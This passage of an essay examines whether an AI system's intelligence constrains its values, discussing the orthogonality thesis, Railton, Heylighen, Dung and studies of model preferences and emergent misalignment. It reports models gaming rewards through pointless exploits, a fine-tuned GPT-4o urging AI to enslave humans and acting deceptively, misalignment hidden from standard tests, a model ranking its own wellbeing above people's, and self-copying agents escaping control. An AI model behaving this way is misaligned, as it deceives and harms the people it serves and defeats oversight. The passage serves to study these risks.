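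Oxford University Press's post similarly argues that a superintelligence can be reliably good to people only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals, pleasures and disappointments, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kant is right, its values would then converge with those of other rational agents, and it might discover that human beings don't matter. Trying to make a machine friendly could therefore make people worse off than not trying. The argument depends on a long chain of assumptions. A good nurse can look after a patient whose illness she has never had, so a machine might help people reliably without sharing their inner life.

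Moral reasoning might also leave a superintelligence unable to act. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that this is a realistic possibility because the goals the machine might adopt would conflict. Such a machine would be less threatening than one that tried to make hedonium, though he draws no firm conclusions.

### One, several or many end points

Häggström, using a picture from Armstrong, places the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis at opposite extremes. Under the Tall Order, machines that reflect on their goals all end up with the same one, while the orthogonality thesis allows them to end up with almost any. Häggström notes that even the Tall Order might allow a few different outcomes if morality leaves some choices open and machines choose differently.

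In his own paper, Armstrong separates two ways of denying orthogonality for the superintelligences people might build. "Incompleteness" is the view that there are large categories of goals these machines could not have. "Convergence" is the much stronger view that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range people have now. If incompleteness were true, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but people would not necessarily be safe.

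Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely. He says it sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all highly efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He also considers an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Someone could connect it to a machine of human-level intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine would use the oracle to find the action that would produce the most paperclips and then perform it, so the pair would act as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Such an oracle is therefore possible only if such a maximiser is possible.

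Someone who accepts the Tall Order could reply that the oracle would know right from wrong and refuse to help. This reply implies that even a system built only to make predictions would have to care about morality. Weather models predict storms without any concern for people, and it isn't clear at what point better predictions would require it.

Human societies don't provide much evidence of convergence on a single moral view either. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider it unlikely that most people will eventually find the correct moral view and act on it, even with advice from superintelligent AI. They think much of today's moral agreement is instrumental. For example, people with very different final goals can all support peace and prosperity because both are useful for almost any goal. They also think past moral progress may have been partly luck.

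There could also be several end points, each of which attracts the goals near it. Suppose a machine's goal gives some weight between 0 and 1 to human welfare and the rest to paperclips. The designers aim for 0.6 but miss slightly. In the middle row of this table, reflection pushes any weight above 0.5 up to 1 and any weight below 0.5 down to 0:

| Possible end points | Goal that starts at 0.55 | Goal that starts at 0.45 |
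|---|---|---|
| Almost every goal | Stays at 0.55 | Stays at 0.45 |
| Two, at 0 and 1 | Rises to 1 | Falls to 0 |
| One, fixed by morality | Ends wherever morality requires | Ends in the same place |

If there are two end points, reflection completely corrects the smaller mistake but turns the slightly larger one into a disaster. Häggström concludes that in such a world designers would mainly need to find out which end points are good for people and make sure that a machine's goal starts close enough to one of them. If morality fixed a single end point, the designers' choice of goal would affect only what the machine did before reaching it.

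## Systems whose abilities and values are learned together

The machines discussed so far start with a goal and may revise it later. But a real machine has to acquire its goals as well as its abilities. If one learning process produces both, machines that become intelligent might usually acquire certain values too.

### Railton's root connection

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that there might be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm. If neither capacity can develop fully without the other, removing a machine's ethics would make it worse at solving problems in general. People often imagine instead that engineers would build a general intelligence first and add ethics afterwards, in which case they could also remove the ethics without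 damaging the intelligence.

Much of his evidence comes from infants. A baby depends on other people, so she has to learn to predict them. By nine months, infants can work out someone's goal from their actions. To predict people better, a child has to represent what they want and believe from their point of view instead of her own, and ethical judgment requires the same skill. By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule that they think is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

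Learning also takes trust. A child who relied on no one until she had proof they were reliable would never get the experience she needed to find out. Railton reports that two-year-old children solve problems on their own about as well as chimpanzees of the same age. But the children spontaneously join in a shared task and divide the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. He thinks language and culture grew out of this willingness to cooperate.

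He also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Intelligent, successful manipulators are a harder case for him. He replies that they exploit communities that more cooperative people sustain, and that exploiting a community of knowledge is different from being able to build one.

Railton says that an artificial system could take part in a kind of empathy if it modelled people's inner states and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. The need to predict people explains why a system would model them, but not why it would give their goals intrinsic weight. A confidence trickster also needs an accurate model of his victims, and he can have one without caring about their goals. Cooperation doesn't explain the intrinsic weight either. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would all want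 the same thing, so they could trust one another completely and share everything they learned while having no concern for people.

### Values as a filter

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) extends the argument to all living things. He holds that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms to survive and grow. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its dislike of the taste is also a prediction that the berry is poisonous. Values also filter what the animal sees, so that it notices dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background.

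Heylighen argues that no intelligence could manage without such a filter, because of the frame problem. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, avoids this search by going straight to continuations that resemble the human writing it learned from. That writing reflects the values of the people who wrote it, so the model will almost certainly complete "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He thinks a model told to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

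If he is right, Müller and Cannon can say what, other than an agent's goal, makes something relevant. A language model would learn from people what is relevant, along with many of their values.

But AlphaZero handles the same explosion of possibilities in chess with a filter it learned entirely from winning and losing, so the necessary filter needn't contain any morals. The comparison with organisms gives no reason to expect good values either, since Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness. Human writing also includes war plans and crime novels, so what counts as a plausible continuation depends on the context. The agents that OpenAI tested in July, which acted on outside systems in pursuit of their task, were built with this technology. Heylighen's argument gives a reason to expect fewer monstrous plans from systems that learn from human text, but it doesn't show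 that such plans are impossible.

### An objection to the definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object to defining intelligence as a means to whatever ends an agent has. They call this view the "instrumentality thesis" and find it in Russell, Legg and Hutter, and Bostrom. In their view, "intelligent", like "healthy", evaluates a thing as well as describing it, so no definition can be neutral. The instrumental definition favours machines that pursue their designers' goals efficiently and can't question them. A different definition could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Machines built to that standard might disagree with people about final goals.

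Railton would want some of that disagreement. He accepts that it is dangerous to build a highly capable agent that can question its goals on grounds of harm or bias, but thinks it is more dangerous to build one that can't.

The instrumentality thesis is about what "intelligence" means, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat them as the same thesis. If judging goals well is part of intelligence, a machine that thinks only paperclips matter is less intelligent than its engineering skill suggests, but it is no less dangerous. The objection works better as a warning to developers. If they measure only how well machines reach the goals people set, they are more likely to build machines that are good at nothing else.

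### Possible goals and likely goals

Dung points out that Railton's view is, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton doesn't claim that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. But if learning to be intelligent normally brought good values with it, a superintelligence with terrible goals would be unlikely, and the argument for existential risk would be much weaker.

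The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what can happen, not about what is likely. A well-shuffled pack of cards can come out in perfect order, but nobody expects it to. In the earlier invented example, an escaped superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of having a fatal goal, and the overall risk was 1 per cent. If abilities and values are so entangled that this chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the overall risk falls to 0.01 per cent, but the orthogonality thesis is just as true as before.

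The risk argument therefore needs some estimate of which goals are likely, even if Railton is wrong. Developers don't choose goals at random, and most of them are trying to avoid the fatal ones, so training isn't equally likely to produce every possible goal. Even if only a tiny share of possible goals are safe for people, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would almost certainly have an unsafe one. Developers may fail, but we can't work out how often from the number of possible goals.

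Even a small chance of a fatal goal in each machine could add up across many machines. If people built 1,000 superintelligences and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal goal, the chance that at least one had such a goal would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Machines that learned from the same data would not be independent, though. The chance that at least one had a fatal goal would then be lower, but if one did, more of the others would probably share it.

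### Dung's test

Dung holds that critics of the orthogonality thesis must show that certain abilities require particular final goals. He says that the argument from entanglement doesn't even attempt this, because it confuses skill at moral reasoning with moral goals. That is unfair to Railton, whose notion of sensitivity to ethics includes responding appropriately to ethical considerations as well as noticing them. If full intelligence can't develop without that capacity, it does require certain goals, or something close to them. However, Railton gives little evidence that intelligence requires responding appropriately as well as noticing.

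Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A system can become excellent at earning almost any reward its designers choose, even one that makes little sense, provided that the reward isn't so rare that learning never starts. For example, game-playing systems often become very skilled at a pointless exploit, such as moving in circles indefinitely, that earns points without playing as the designers intended. If the reward fixes a system's final goal, skill and goals are independent in these systems.

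One weakness of the evidence is that a system may learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. If they reward a robot for reaching a door that is always on the left, it may learn to go left instead. Dung relies on a modest notion of a goal, as a pattern in behaviour, but the robot's behaviour in training fits both goals equally well.

The other weakness is that the reward limits what the system can learn. A program that earns all its points by circling gets better at circling, but nothing rewards it for learning chemistry or diplomacy. The examples show that nearly any reward can produce *some* skill, but the orthogonality thesis requires that nearly any goal can go with the same high level of *general* skill.

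Dung recognises this gap and calls it an open question whether a wide variety of rewards could teach a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some rewards could, a system's abilities would indirectly restrict its goals. He is also unsure whether his argument covers systems that learn in ways other than from rewards, since it is harder to say what their final goals are.

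Language models first acquire broad knowledge by predicting text, and developers then use rewards to shape the models' behavior. The later training doesn't have to teach a model chemistry from scratch, for example, because the model has already learned some from the text. This could make it easier to give a capable system a strange goal, unless the model has also learned hard-to-change values from the text.

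### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such values in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They also swapped the order of the options, since a model might favour whichever came first.

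Their statistical model gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a language model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose x has an average utility of 1.0 with a variance of 0.09, and y has an average utility of 0.5 with a variance of 0.16. The averages differ by 0.5, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so the probability is Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

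The formula fitted more capable models better. Circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had more similar preferences, even when they came from different families.

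Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because developers train them on much of the same text. More capable models may absorb the opinions in that text more accurately, and so come to agree more closely. This would be a simpler explanation than intelligence itself leading minds to the same values. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different texts and see whether they still agreed.

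Companies train their assistants to behave in similar ways, which could also contribute to the convergence. Weaker models answer less consistently, and this randomness would make their preferences look unlike those of other models, so part of the apparent convergence may just be a reduction in noise. The models' stated preferences between sentences are also weak evidence about what they would do with real power.

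The preferences were not reliably good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These results would be strange if greater capability were leading models to moral truth. However, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by retraining it to match a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The shared values were therefore a common result of training, but a model of that capability could have others.

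### What a little insecure code changed

Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a small amount of extra training can greatly change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

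According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the later journal article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. The researchers chose the questions, so 20 per cent isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

Betley and colleagues repeated the insecure-code training 10 times with different random seeds, and trained each of three comparison groups 6 times. Models trained to write secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The effect also disappeared when the insecure code had a harmless purpose, such as teaching computer security, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The model may have learned something more general from the concealment, such as how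 a person who secretly harms others behaves, but according to Nature Asia, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Later tests confirmed the effect but found it uneven. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on a general test of alignment. But the effect was uncommon among open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. This may be partly because models with higher starting scores had more room to drop.

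*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. All four models' alignment scores fell after training on insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, rather than code, had similar effects on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

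Standard tests can miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The models looked aligned in standard tests but gave more misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned coding. The rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code in the training data. Measurements of a model's values may therefore depend heavily on the context in which it is tested.

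These experiments support part of Railton's picture, because they show that a model's conduct in one area is connected with its conduct in others. But his picture also requires a connection between ethics and general ability, and the evidence on that point is less favourable, since the altered GPT-4o could still hold a conversation and deceive people. A proper test would compare its problem-solving before and after the training. If the training changed its conduct but reduced its general ability little or not at all, that ability must depend much less on ethics than Railton suggests.

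Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Earlier learning seems to influence which values later training produces. This is evidence about which goals are likely, but much weaker evidence about which are possible, because one clear example is enough to show that a goal is possible. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code shows that a model of its ability can behave badly, but its answers to a few questions don't establish that it has a final goal, and it is far from a superintelligence.

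### Learning without people

A machine whose abilities and values are entangled could still take part in an intelligence explosion or escape human control. A model with mostly human values, for example, could become an excellent AI researcher. The explosion might then weaken the connection between its abilities and those values. AlphaZero reached superhuman play without training on human games. If later generations of AI also learned less from human writing and more from trial and error, their training on human text would be a weaker reason to expect human-like values.

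Heylighen doubts that self-improvement could go very far this way. A machine that works only on itself gets no new information about the world, and he thinks it would soon face diminishing returns. To understand societies, markets or ecosystems much better, it would have to keep interacting with them. That might slow an explosion and keep machines dependent on people for longer.

Heylighen makes an exception to his reassuring view of AI for agents that could copy themselves with small variations. Today's systems survive in the market by being useful to people, but these agents would survive by making more copies. They might compete with people for electricity, and values that helped them get it would spread even if no developer had chosen those values.
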